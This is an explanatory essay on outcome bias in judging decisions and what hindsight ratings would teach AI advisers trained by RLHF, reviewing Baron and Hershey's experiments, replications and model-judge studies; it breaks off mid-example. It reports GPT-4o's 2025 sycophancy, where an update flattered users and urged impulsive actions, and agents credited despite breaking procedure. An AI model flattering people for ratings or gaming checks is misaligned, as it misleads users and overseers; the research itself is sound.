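# Outcome bias in ratings of advice and decisions, and what it would teach an AI adviser

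## Decisions, results and the ratings used to train an adviser

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, even though the result adds no relevant information about the decision. It matters wherever people judge a choice after the event, as in malpractice suits, elections and business management. It also matters for AI systems that give advice, because developers train them partly on ratings of their answers, and some researchers want raters to see how the advice turned out before they rate it.

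*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) includes two medical cases in which the quality of a decision doesn't match its result. In one, a man of 55 has a heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. Even if the figure of 70 applies only to survivors, surgery gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 expected years, against 10 years in pain without it. His physician decides to operate, which is a good decision on these figures, but the man dies.

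In the other case, a woman has a 5% chance of a cancer, and she and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of women without cancer. A positive X-ray would raise the probability to only about 17% (0.04 divided by 0.23), still below their threshold. Neither result should change what they do, and the test has costs and dangers. The physician makes a poor decision and orders it anyway, but the outcome is good, because the X-ray is negative and the woman turns out to have no cancer.

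Decision quality is how good a choice was given the information, the chances and the stakes at the time. The result is what happened afterwards, and luck is the part of the result that the decision did not control and nobody could foresee. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, compared every real decision to a bet, which is good or bad because of its stakes and odds, whatever it then pays. An ex-ante judgment follows that rule by using only what the decision-maker could have known when choosing. An ex-post judgment comes from someone who knows the result. That person can still judge the decision by its stakes and odds, and outcome bias is the failure to do so.

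### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Knowing a result can also make people think it had been more probable beforehand than they would otherwise have judged. This is called hindsight bias. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave people descriptions of events, told some of them how the events had ended, and found that this knowledge raised the probability they assigned to the reported ending. They were largely unaware of the influence. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications kept by a network for reproducible research, lists one successful replication of this study, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures.

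The bypass case shows how hindsight bias differs from outcome bias. A rater who learns that the man died shows hindsight bias if they now think the physician should have put the risk at 20% when the evidence supported 8%. If they accept the 8% but still rate the decision lower because he died, they show outcome bias. Both biases can affect the same rating. Baron and Hershey describe the result as influencing the rating both directly and through the judged probability. To isolate the direct effect, they stated the probabilities outright.

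In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) tried to establish, for one real decision, whether outcomes make ratings harsher or kinder through hindsight bias, or whether hindsight bias influences ratings separately. About two weeks after the 2012 Games closed, they began asking people in Britain and Germany how well the Games had gone, how foreseeable that had been, and how good the International Olympic Committee's 2005 decision to choose London had been. Among the 282 people whose answers they analysed, those who thought the Games a greater success also thought better of the decision (the correlation was 0.46 in the British sample and 0.36 in the German one). Perceived success and perceived foreseeability each independently predicted the rating of the decision, success more strongly, and the study found no evidence that success affected the rating through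 foreseeability.

That is a reason to treat the two biases as separate, though not a strong one. The respondents couldn't be randomly assigned to a good or a bad Olympics, and someone who had wanted London to host from the start would probably rate both the Games and the decision highly. The respondents also didn't know what the committee had known, so some of the result's influence on their ratings may have been reasonable.

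### What the actor knew and what the judge knows

This last difficulty is general. Baron and Hershey handle it by sorting information about possible results and their probabilities into three classes:

- Actor information: what only the decision-maker knew at the time of the decision.
- Judge information: what only the judge knows at the time of the rating. In the cases that concern them, the result belongs here.
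- Joint information: what the decision-maker knew then and the judge knows now.

If the physician in the bypass case had examined the man and the judge has not seen the findings, the man's death makes it somewhat more likely that the physician ignored a worrying finding. A judge who lowers the rating for that reason may be right to. So a gap between ratings after good and bad results does not establish a bias, because it might reflect sensible guesses about things the judge could not see.

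This defence fails if the judge knows the result and every relevant fact the physician knew, because the result can't then be evidence of a hidden fact. The decision was the same whether the man lived or died, so any difference in its rating is an error. Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to meet this condition. They gave participants the probabilities, told them in the later medical cases that the physician had no further relevant information, and used a fair roulette wheel to determine the result in the money cases. Results still affected ratings. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues later repeated the first experiment with 692 people.

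A participant might disbelieve the instructions and suspect that the physician knew more. Baron and Hershey answer that the participant's judgment would still be biased if there were no good reason for the disbelief. They seem right that it would be biased, but their answer doesn't establish why. The cause matters because a rater who distrusts the stated facts needs a different remedy from one who accepts them and blames the physician anyway.

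### How ratings train a model

An AI adviser is a language model that answers questions such as which laptop to buy or whether to accept a job offer. Engineers call the trained model a policy, meaning a rule that determines what advice a person gets in each situation. Ratings shape the policy through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

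Developers start with a model that can only continue a text and teach it to answer questions by training it on examples of good answers. They then collect labels, which are ratings, comparisons or pass/fail marks attached to outputs and used to train a model. Usually a rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The rater is often a person but can be a second language model.

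Raters cannot mark every answer that the policy will produce in training, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. In the standard formula, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, also use, the difference between two scores fixes how often a rater should prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

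When two answers have equal scores, the model predicts that raters will split evenly between them. If raters prefer A in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.1 points ahead. The reward model thus uses separate comparisons to put answers on a single scale, and it can also score answers that no rater has seen.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score if the policy drifts too far from the model they started with. Some methods leave out the reward model and adjust the policy directly on the comparisons, but the labels still determine which answers become more probable. Lambert warns that the reward signal is at best a proxy for what developers want,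 and that a policy can be optimised too far against it. The score then keeps rising after the answers have stopped getting better for the people who receive them.

OpenAI had a version of this problem in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI thought that several changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. The tests before launch had also been misleading, because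 the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

RLHF is only one part of how developers now train a model after its initial training on text. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. Advice about an uncertain future has no known answer to check it against when the adviser gives it. People can check the result later, but it depends partly on luck.

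A hindsight label is a rating given after the rater has seen a real or simulated result of the advice. Researchers propose such labels because ratings given immediately can reward advice that pleases people but later harms them, as when a shopper enjoys an optimistic answer about a product, buys it and regrets the purchase. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from the advice and show it to the rater before asking for a rating, so the adviser gains less by raising false hopes. This also puts the rater in the position of Baron and Hershey's participants, who knew the outcome when they rated the choice.

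### An example with three options

We can calculate what such a rater would teach in a simple case. A person asks an adviser which of three offers to take, and takes whichever one the adviser recommends.

| Option | What it pays | Mean payment | Luck if it pays | Luck if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good gamble | £1,000 with a 70% chance, otherwise nothing | £700 | +£300 | −£700 |
| Safe option | £600 for certain | £600 | none | cannot happen |
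| Poor gamble | £1,000 with a 55% chance, otherwise nothing | £550 | +£450 | −£550 |

Decision quality here is the expected value, or mean payment, to the person advised. The good gamble therefore ranks first, the safe option second and the poor gamble third. Luck is the difference between what the person receives and that mean, and for each option it averages out to zero over many tries. Baron and Hershey used a similar choice in one experiment, between a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300.

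This order assumes that value is proportional to money, so that the last £100 of a payment is worth as much to the person as the first. People are often more cautious than that. If someone's satisfaction grew with the square root of the payment, their average satisfaction would be 24.5 for the safe option, 22.1 for the good gamble and 17.4 for the poor gamble, and the safe option would be the right advice. The example assumes proportional value so that a rater who puts the safe option above the good gamble is making a mistake, rather than reasonably allowing for the person's dislike of risk.

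The adviser and the rater both know the chances in the table, and there is no actor information. A rater who gives the good gamble a lower mark when it pays nothing than when it pays £1,000 therefore shows outcome bias. A rater who looked only at the money from a single occasion could not tell the two gambles apart, since each pays either £1,000 or nothing. The poor gamble can also look better than the safe option, because it leaves the person £400 better off in 55 cases out of 100. In the other 45 it leaves them £600 worse off, so on average they lose £50 compared with taking the safe option.

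## How far results change ratings

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to find out how much lower people rate a decision when it turns out badly. Raters always had every relevant fact the decision-maker had. In the four experiments that used rating scales, the average gap between decision ratings after good and bad results ranged from about a twentieth to about a sixth of the scale. Two later studies with far more people found gaps of a tenth to almost a quarter of the scale.

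### Medical decisions

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases, including the bypass operation. They rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 for a decision no better or worse than its opposite. The instructions reminded them to judge the decision itself and the thinking behind it. Fourteen of the cases formed seven pairs that differed only in how things turned out. Every student rated both halves of each pair, with other cases in between. Baron and Hershey report these average ratings:

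| Decision | After success | After failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician decides on the heart operation | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Patient decides on the heart operation | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Physician decides on a liver operation | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Patient decides on a liver operation | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Physician orders a useless test, then treats a foot infection | 1.15 | 1.20 | −0.05 |
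| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease A | −0.07 | −1.30 | 1.23 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests, which indicates disease B | −0.22 | −1.35 | 1.13 |

The average gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 0.70. Students rated the physician's decision close to "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" when the man survived his bypass, but rated the same decision a toss-up when he died.

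Students rated the successful version higher in 44.3% of the 140 pairs of ratings, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both the same in 46.4%. The ties probably make the bias look smaller than it is, because many students said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Baron and Hershey knew that having each student rate both versions would shrink the effect, but they did it because it makes small differences easier to detect.

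The choice between two tests produced the largest gaps. Diseases A and B are equally likely. The test that the physician chose correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B, and the other test identifies 86% and 98%. Surgery always cures A but cures B only a third of the time. Either test therefore leads to a cure in about 59% of patients, so the correct rating is 0. Students' ratings were close to 0 when the patient recovered and about −1.3 when the patient did not. This hints that a bad result lowers ratings more than a good result raises them, but nobody rated this choice without knowing the result. Students might have disliked the chosen test anyway because it misses a fifth of the patients with B, and a recovery might then have raised their ratings to about 0.

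A student might also have suspected that the physician knew something the case did not mention. That suspicion should matter less when the patient decides. The rating gap was smaller for patients' decisions (0.48) than for physicians' (0.80), but it did not disappear.

In the second experiment, 41 students used a finer scale, from 30 to −30. For the same surgical cases, the average gap was about 5 points for physicians' decisions and 4 for patients'. The students also rated a physician who ordered the X-ray that could not change the woman's treatment. Their average rating was 16.8 if she turned out to have no cancer and 11.2 if she had it, although the X-ray was negative in both cases. A physician who did not order it averaged −1.0 if she had no cancer and −9.3 if she did. The mean of these two gaps is about 7 points, twice the 3.5 that Baron and Hershey give in their text.

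Students' misunderstanding of the X-ray decision distorted their ratings far more than the result did. Not ordering the X-ray was the right decision, yet they rated it 18 to 20 points below ordering one, whatever the result, and would have favoured the wrong choice even without knowing how it turned out.

### Money gambles and the option not taken

Real medical decisions are seldom as clear-cut as these, so students may have doubted that they had all the facts. For the third experiment, Baron and Hershey wrote 16 cases about money, all settled by a roulette wheel. In four of them, a 25-year-old man visits a property he might buy and can choose as his prize either $200 or an 80% chance of $300. He has to choose in advance, and he will learn how the gamble came out even if he doesn't take it. This let Baron and Hershey test whether the result of a rejected option also affects the rating.

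Forty students rated the cases on the scale from 30 to −30. In the table, the riskier option has the larger prize and the smaller chance of winning, and the safer option always paid.

| Choice offered | Took riskier option and won | Took riskier option and lost | Took safer option; riskier one would have won | Took safer option; riskier one would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 for certain, or 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 | 9.3 | 15.1 |
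| 25% chance of $200, or 20% chance of $300 | 12.6 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
| $100 for certain, or 50% chance of $200 | 3.0 | −8.9 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| $20 for certain, or 10% chance of $200 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 8.7 | 14.6 |

Winning instead of losing raised the rating by 9.9 points on average. Relative to the rating scale, this was the largest gap in the five experiments. Students rated the winner higher in 60.0% of the pairs and the loser higher in 11.9%. For the 80% gamble, they thought the choice was correct on balance after a win and incorrect on balance after a loss.

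The result of the option not taken also affected ratings, about half as much as the result of the option taken. A man who takes the certain $200 gets $200 wherever the wheel stops, but students rated his choice 5.8 points lower if the gamble would have won him $300. Across the four choices, the average difference was 5.0 points. An adviser could get a lower rating for safe advice that worked as promised if the person later learns that the gamble would have won.

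Students disagreed widely about these gambles. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from their average, was between about 10 and 22 points for each case, at least as large as the average gap. One student's rating is therefore weak evidence of whether the choice had paid off. The gap appears in averages over many people, and a reward model learns those averages.

### Advice and trust

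In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, a patient who cannot decide asks a physician for advice, and the physician knows the patient will follow it. The physician never carries out the procedure and has no say in who does. Baron and Hershey added that condition because students in a pilot study without it had cited surgical skill as a reason to consider the result. The 29 students in the experiment rated each decision and predicted, from 0 to 100, how competent the physician would be as a decision-maker in future. They were asked to imagine that patients would use these predictions to choose a physician.

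After a good result, students rated the decision 2.9 points higher on the 60-point scale, and their predictions of competence were 3.4 points higher. Both effects are small, and in 62% of pairs the students predicted the same competence after either result. But Baron and Hershey analysed only the answers of students who said that the result should not count, and those students are the least likely to show the bias. The students whose decision ratings moved most with the result were largely the ones whose predictions moved most (correlation 0.85), so some of them treated one piece of luck as a reason to expect better or worse advice next time.

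In some of these cases, students read that one hospital study put the death rate at 12% and another, equally credible, put it at 4%. They rated the physician as less competent in those cases, but the result did not change their ratings any more than it did when the rate was a firm 8%.

The fifth experiment measured trust by how much people would pay, and each participant saw only one result. The participants were 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision making. They imagined that another student would twice choose a deck of cards for both of them. A red card would pay each of them $20 and a black card nothing. One deck was an ordinary pack with 26 red cards. The other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix of colours.

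Participants first said whether they would let the other student make two further choices if the experimenter paid them $5 to agree, then $3, and so on down to the point where they would have to pay $5 themselves. Then they read which decks the other student had picked and what cards had come up, and answered the same questions again. The other student always tried both decks and either won twice or lost twice.

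In one version of this experiment, the result does carry information, and it favours the loser. Suppose the student starts with the mystery deck and draws a red card. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, the chance of another red card from that deck is now about two in three. Switching to the ordinary deck, where the chance is one in two, is a mistake. After a black card, the mystery deck's chance of red falls to about one in three and the same switch is right. The student who lost had therefore made the better second choice. Participants' willingness nevertheless moved with the winnings:

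| Decks chosen | Result | More willing | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery, then ordinary | Won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Mystery, then ordinary | Lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary, then mystery | Won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary, then mystery | Lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Only a few participants mentioned that the first card could teach the student about the mystery deck, so most had missed this argument rather than ignored it. Many participants, especially those who read about losses, criticised the student for choosing an unknown deck at all, though that criticism applies equally to a student who chose it and won.

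Participants answered the same questions before and after the outcome, so this experiment can show whether good and bad luck count equally. They had roughly equal effects on willingness, which rose in 18 of 56 participants after a win and fell in 20 of 55 after a loss. The effects were less even when participants rated the other student as a decision-maker. Most answered "average", but after losses 11 people rated the student below average and 2 above, while after wins 4 chose below and 6 above.

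This is also the only one of the five experiments in which the rater shares in the result, as a person who follows advice does. But the money was imaginary, and 67 of the 111 participants did not change their answers.

### Larger samples

All five experiments used students, and the first had only 20 of them. For their replication, Aiyer and colleagues recruited 692 people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them only the bypass case. They preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses and exclusion rules before collecting data. Each participant read one version of the case, so nobody could copy an earlier answer or see that only the result varied. Before rating the decision, participants had to correctly identify who had made it, how the operation had ended and what percentage of patients die from it.

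On the scale from 3 to −3, the physician's decision averaged 1.81 when the man lived and 0.45 when he died. The patient's decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90. Researchers often compare such gaps by dividing them by the standard deviation of the ratings, which gives 1.10 for the physician (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26) and 0.77 for the patient (0.62 to 0.93). For Baron and Hershey's students, the figures are 0.53 and 0.21. Aiyer and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two sets, because the designs differ and because they tested only one case, which might be unusually strong.

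Participants judged the physician and the patient similarly after a success, but were harsher on the physician than on the patient after a failure. They also disagreed more when the patient died, with a standard deviation of 1.55 for the physician's decision, compared with 0.84 after a success. Some evidently still judged the decision by the stated odds after the death, while others condemned it.

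Neither study included a group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so the ratings don't show how much of the gap is credit for success and how much is blame for failure.

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, gave a version of the bypass case to 2,058 people in the United States, recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant again saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. About four weeks later, participants rated the same case with the same outcome again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The gap narrowed from 0.78 to 0.60, mostly because ratings of the failed decision rose. These gaps are about 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics on the assumption that the two groups were similar in size.

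The two versions also gave different risks. People who read that the operation succeeded were told that 8% of patients die from it, while those who read that the man died were told 2%. On the earlier assumptions, surgery with a 2% risk gives him 0.98 × 15 = 14.7 expected years, against 13.8 at 8%. The decision that failed was therefore the better one, and a rater who used only the stated facts should have scored it higher. This makes the test stricter than the original. The gap of 0.78 probably understates the effect of the result, because the lower risk should have raised ratings of the failed operation. This may partly explain why the gap is smaller than the 1.36 that Aiyer and colleagues found for physicians, though the participants and the wording of the scale also differed.

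Expressing each gap as a share of its scale makes the studies easier to compare:

| Study | Who rated | Results each person saw | Gap | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, first experiment | 20 students | Both | 0.70 of 6 | 12% |
| Baron and Hershey, money gambles | 40 students | Both | 9.9 of 60 | 17% |
| Baron and Hershey, physician as adviser | 29 students who thought results should not count | Both | 2.9 of 60 | 5% |
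| Aiyer and colleagues, physician decides | 345 people online | One | 1.36 of 6 | 23% |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient decides | 347 people online | One | 0.86 of 6 | 14% |
| Toubia and colleagues, first asking | 2,058 US adults | One | 0.78 of 6 | 13% |

A rater who labels advice usually sees only one outcome, real or simulated. The last three rows are closer to that situation than the first three, so they give a better idea of how large an effect to expect. But all three use the same medical story. For decisions about money, where the facts are clearest, the evidence still comes from a few dozen students.

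### Whether people think results should count

Most of Baron and Hershey's students showed the bias even though they thought the result shouldn't affect their ratings. At the end of the first experiment, the last eight students were asked whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still rated successes significantly higher than failures. Four of the eight were confident that the result had not influenced them. Their average gaps between successes and failures were 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points, two of which were above the average for the whole group.

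In the experiment about advice, Baron and Hershey asked everyone in writing whether results were relevant. Most students again said they were not, many with good arguments. Many of these students also admitted that the results had probably influenced them and that they had not thought about the matter until asked. The course members in the card experiment were similar. One whose trust had changed with the winnings wrote that "the success may well be random". Only one person who showed the bias in that experiment gave the result as a reason.

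Aiyer and colleagues found almost the reverse. Participants rated whether one should take the outcome into account in evaluating the decision, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The average was above 4 in all four groups, and only 44 of 705 people, before exclusions, answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated the decision higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96), a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. The estimate is rough because the group is so small (the confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08), but it agrees with the older finding that people who say outcomes shouldn't count are still influenced by them.

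Both teams asked the question after the ratings, so its timing does not explain why the answers differ. One possible reason is that the students had just rated several pairs of cases that were identical except for the result, which made it easy to see what the question was about. Someone who has read a single case about a man who died might take "the outcome" to include the risks and benefits of the operation. Students who take part in university experiments may also think about decisions differently from people who answer surveys online.

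The discrepancy matters for collecting labels. If people like those on Mechanical Turk mean what they say, most of them use the result deliberately and wouldn't feel criticized if told that it influenced their rating. But when Aiyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings, only 16.5% gave the result as the reason, so raters' explanations would be a poor way to find out who had relied on it.

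### People with expertise or money at stake

Professionals might do better than students, since they judge decisions for a living and have more to lose by judging badly. Some of the earliest evidence comes from a 1981 study of nurses by Mitchell and Kalb, which Baron and Hershey describe. The nurses read about lapses such as leaving a bed rail down, after which the patient either fell out of bed or came to no harm. The result affected how likely the nurses thought the harm had been and how responsible they held their colleague. Baron and Hershey do not count this as a clear case of outcome bias. A fall might mean that the patient was confused or restless, which the nurse on duty could have known, and people can reasonably assign more responsibility for worse harm without thinking the decision worse. Baron and Hershey have the same reservation about a 1984 study by Zakay, in which managers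 named good results as one of their criteria for judging other managers' decisions.

A basketball team that loses by a point has played about as well as one that wins by a point, so a narrow loss is hardly better evidence against the coach's strategy than a narrow win. Aiyer and colleagues cite Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), who found that coaches were more likely to revise their strategies after a loss, even when it was narrow and uninformative. These coaches were experienced, and the decisions affected their own jobs. The comparison doesn't show whether coaches change too much after narrow losses or too little after narrow wins.

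Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by König-Kersting and others on risky investments. The investments' results affected how much people trusted a financial agent, even when chance alone determined those results. The study resembles the card experiment, with an agent in place of a fellow student.

Whether experience protects people from outcome bias is unclear. The same review cites one study in medicine suggesting that the bias weakens with seniority, and another suggesting that it strengthens when people have their professional identity in mind. Senior clinicians may have seen enough good decisions end badly to give less weight to a single death. But people who see themselves above all as professionals may feel that a colleague's failure reflects on the profession, and so judge it more harshly.

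### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model in place of a human rater, so it matters whether models share the bias. Researchers have tested models for related errors, but few have asked a model to rate the same decision with a good result and with a bad one, then compared the ratings.

Toubia and colleagues ran the closest thing to such a test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, each participant's answers to a long series of questions and told it to answer new ones as that person would. These simulated people rated the bypass decision between "correct" and "clearly correct" after either result, with no significant difference between the two.

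That is weak evidence that the model is free of outcome bias. It was imitating someone else, not giving its own judgment. The ratings were so close to the top of the scale that they left little room for a gap between the two versions, and the lower stated risk in the failed version could have cancelled a small one. The simulated people also trusted medicine much more than the real ones did. When offered a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it but prevents a flu with a 10% chance of killing its victims, about 45% of the real participants refused it, compared with 4% of the simulated ones.

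Other findings point the opposite way. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated an experiment on hindsight and legal responsibility with language models and found much larger effects in the models than in people. It also cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that models' judgments of medical cases shifted when the models saw the complete course of events. Both concern hindsight bias rather than outcome bias, but a model judge that reads about a real result without a stated probability could make both errors.

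*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a fault in model judges called fallacy oversight, in which a judge may ignore logical errors in the steps of an answer and look only at whether the final result is correct. Some automatic checks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have a similar weakness. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in which checks of the final state gave credit to agents that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing. Luck plays a smaller part here than in the bypass case, because a sum has the same answer each time someone works it out.

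Nakayashiki tested the effect of luck directly, though he measured what models chose to do next, not how they rated a decision. He invented 256 settings in which an agent repeats a routine task, such as sending invoices, with either of two tools. A log of 180 to 365 past runs for each tool shows that one succeeds 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The log is long enough that no single further result could change which tool has the better record.

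In the first step of the test, a model reads about one run, in which the agent picked a tool and succeeded or failed by chance, and writes a lesson for future runs. In the second step, a fresh session of the same model receives the log, the result of that run and one note, and names the tool it would use next. The note is either the lesson or a comparison text, such as a true but irrelevant fact about the task. Nakayashiki fixed the design and analysis in advance and collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models.

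A chance failure of the better tool led models to switch to the worse one mainly when a model had turned the failure into advice. With the full log and an irrelevant note, models switched in only 0.4% of cases after such a failure. When the note was the lesson written from that failure, they switched in 11.6% of cases. When it was a lesson written from a success of the same tool, the rate stayed at 0.4%.

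Not all of this switching is an error, because a model might reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool had developed a fault, much as a judge might take a patient's death as a sign that the physician overlooked something. In half of the settings, the log included a note that failures were independent, one-off events, which rules out this reasoning. The lesson's effect was 4.2 percentage points in those settings and 18.1 points in the rest.

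Lucky successes had almost no such effect. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the resulting lesson made the models only 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose it again. Nakayashiki claims only that the effect is below 10 points, and does not conclude that lucky successes are harmless. This difference between failures and successes may also come partly from his instructions for writing lessons, which he took from an existing memory system for agents. After a failure, they called for concrete recovery procedures, which encourages the writer to recommend a change even when none is needed. With the same instruction for successes and failures, which also let the writer say that nothing needed changing, the rate of switching after a failure fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

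Bad luck carried over in six models (Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max), with an effect of 35 percentage points in one case. The effect was below 10 points for three Claude 5.5 models and two GPT-6 models. Nakayashiki calls this comparison exploratory. Because each model read only its own lessons, the comparison also cannot show whether the weaker results came from writing bad lessons or from relying on them.

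A model judge that writes a critique of advice before scoring it also describes a single result and then relies on that description, so it could make the same error. But choosing between two tools with a long record is much simpler than rating advice about a job or an operation, where nobody has a log of 300 earlier attempts.

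## Why results change ratings, and when they should

Psychologists have proposed several causes of outcome bias, but none fits all the evidence. Some are plain errors. Others are habits that are sensible when the judge has little else to go on, because a result can then be good evidence about a decision, but people carry them over to cases where they don't work.

### Results and the judged odds

If a risk looks larger after a bad result, the decision to take it looks worse. In his experiment on hindsight bias, Fischhoff gave students in Israel short passages about four events, two from history and two from psychotherapy, each with four possible endings. One passage described a campaign that British forces in India began in 1814 against the Gurkas of Nepal. He told some students that one of the four endings had happened, whether or not it had.

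Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind that Fischhoff made, students gave an ending a higher chance if they had read that it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average, even though most of the reports were false. He then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known. The successful replication in FORRT's list repeated this second experiment and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

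It is less clear that these shifts cause outcome bias. Quinn, Pezzo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does Hindsight Bias Mediate Outcome Bias?* with three cases, each judged by about 80 to 120 people: a couple who put their life savings into a mutual fund, a social worker who did not report a child's broken arm as possible abuse, and a gun-control law. People rated the decision and estimated the relevant probability, such as the chance that the fund would rise. Even after accounting for these probabilities, the result had a large effect on ratings in all three cases. Shifted probabilities explained none of the result's effect for the investment and at most a small part for the other two. In the first two cases, people also said how sure one should be before acting, and changes in that standard did not explain the effect either.

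The work is a conference poster with small samples, but its results agree with what Blank and colleagues found about the London Olympics. Quinn and colleagues also cite a contrary finding by Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016), in which foreseeability helped explain judgments of negligence in a murder case. Calling someone negligent implies that they should have seen the harm coming, so how likely people think the outcome was may matter more in judging negligence than in rating a law or an investment.

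Baron and Hershey provide stronger evidence, because they found a gap in ratings even when the probabilities were stated. Hindsight bias can still widen the gap when nobody has stated the odds, as with most advice about jobs or purchases.

### Arguments that come to mind

When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death becomes the most obvious argument against operating. Someone who then tries to reconsider the decision from the beginning may still give it too much weight. Fischhoff's students showed a similar effect when they rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses got an average rating of 5.8 from students who read that the British had won and 4.1 from those who read that the Gurkas had.

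Baron and Hershey tested this explanation in their second and third experiments. After rating each decision, students rated the importance of arguments for and against it from 0 to 30. One argument was that the operation might cause death, which would be worse than living ten more years. Baron and Hershey added up the ratings of the arguments for the decision, subtracted the ratings of those against it, and compared the balance after good and bad results.

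The balance of arguments was more favourable to physicians' decisions to operate after a success. It hardly changed with the result for patients' decisions to have the same operations or for the X-ray decisions, although the result did change the ratings of those decisions. In the money gambles, the balance changed with the result of the option the man took but not with that of the option he turned down. Baron and Hershey could not explain why physicians' decisions differed from the others, and they concluded that attention to arguments only partly explains outcome bias.

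Even that may be too generous, because the students rated the arguments after rating the decision and might have chosen the arguments to fit the rating they had already given.

### Luck, doubt and blame

Some people seem to treat luck as a personal trait. In Baron and Hershey's study of advice, one student wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Another thought every doctor has some intuition, so the more competent doctor will tend to decide better. Baron and Hershey connect such answers with a 1975 study by Langer, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had chosen its number. But they didn't test this explanation, and both answers come from the minority who thought results should count.

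Raters' doubt that they had all the facts might help explain why the gap was larger for physicians than for patients. It cannot explain the gap in the money gambles, because the man could not know anything about a roulette wheel that the raters didn't.

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people learn a useful rule, that bad results often come from bad decisions, and keep applying it even when they have no doubts and already know everything the rule would help them guess. They may also learn it by watching others get punished for reasonable decisions that went wrong. This explanation fits the gambles as well as the operations, but it is hard to test because it predicts a gap between ratings after good and bad results in almost every case.

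Raters may also judge blame when asked about quality. In a 1966 study by Walster, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. Baron and Hershey have the same reservation about this study as about the study of nurses, because "responsible" can mean how much punishment someone deserves. They asked about the quality of thinking instead, and ratings still differed with the outcome, even among students who said that results were irrelevant to that quality. Confusion with blame is therefore unlikely to explain their findings. It is harder to rule out for the online participants of Aiyer and colleagues, most of whom thought that the outcome should count. Their judgments of the decision-maker's responsibility also differed with the outcome, so some of them may have been rating blame.

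### When a result is evidence

Suppose half of all advisers are competent and recommend the good gamble from the earlier example, which has a 70% chance of paying £1,000. The other half are incompetent and recommend the poor gamble, which has a 55% chance of paying the same sum. A user follows the advice without knowing which gamble it was, and learns only whether it paid.

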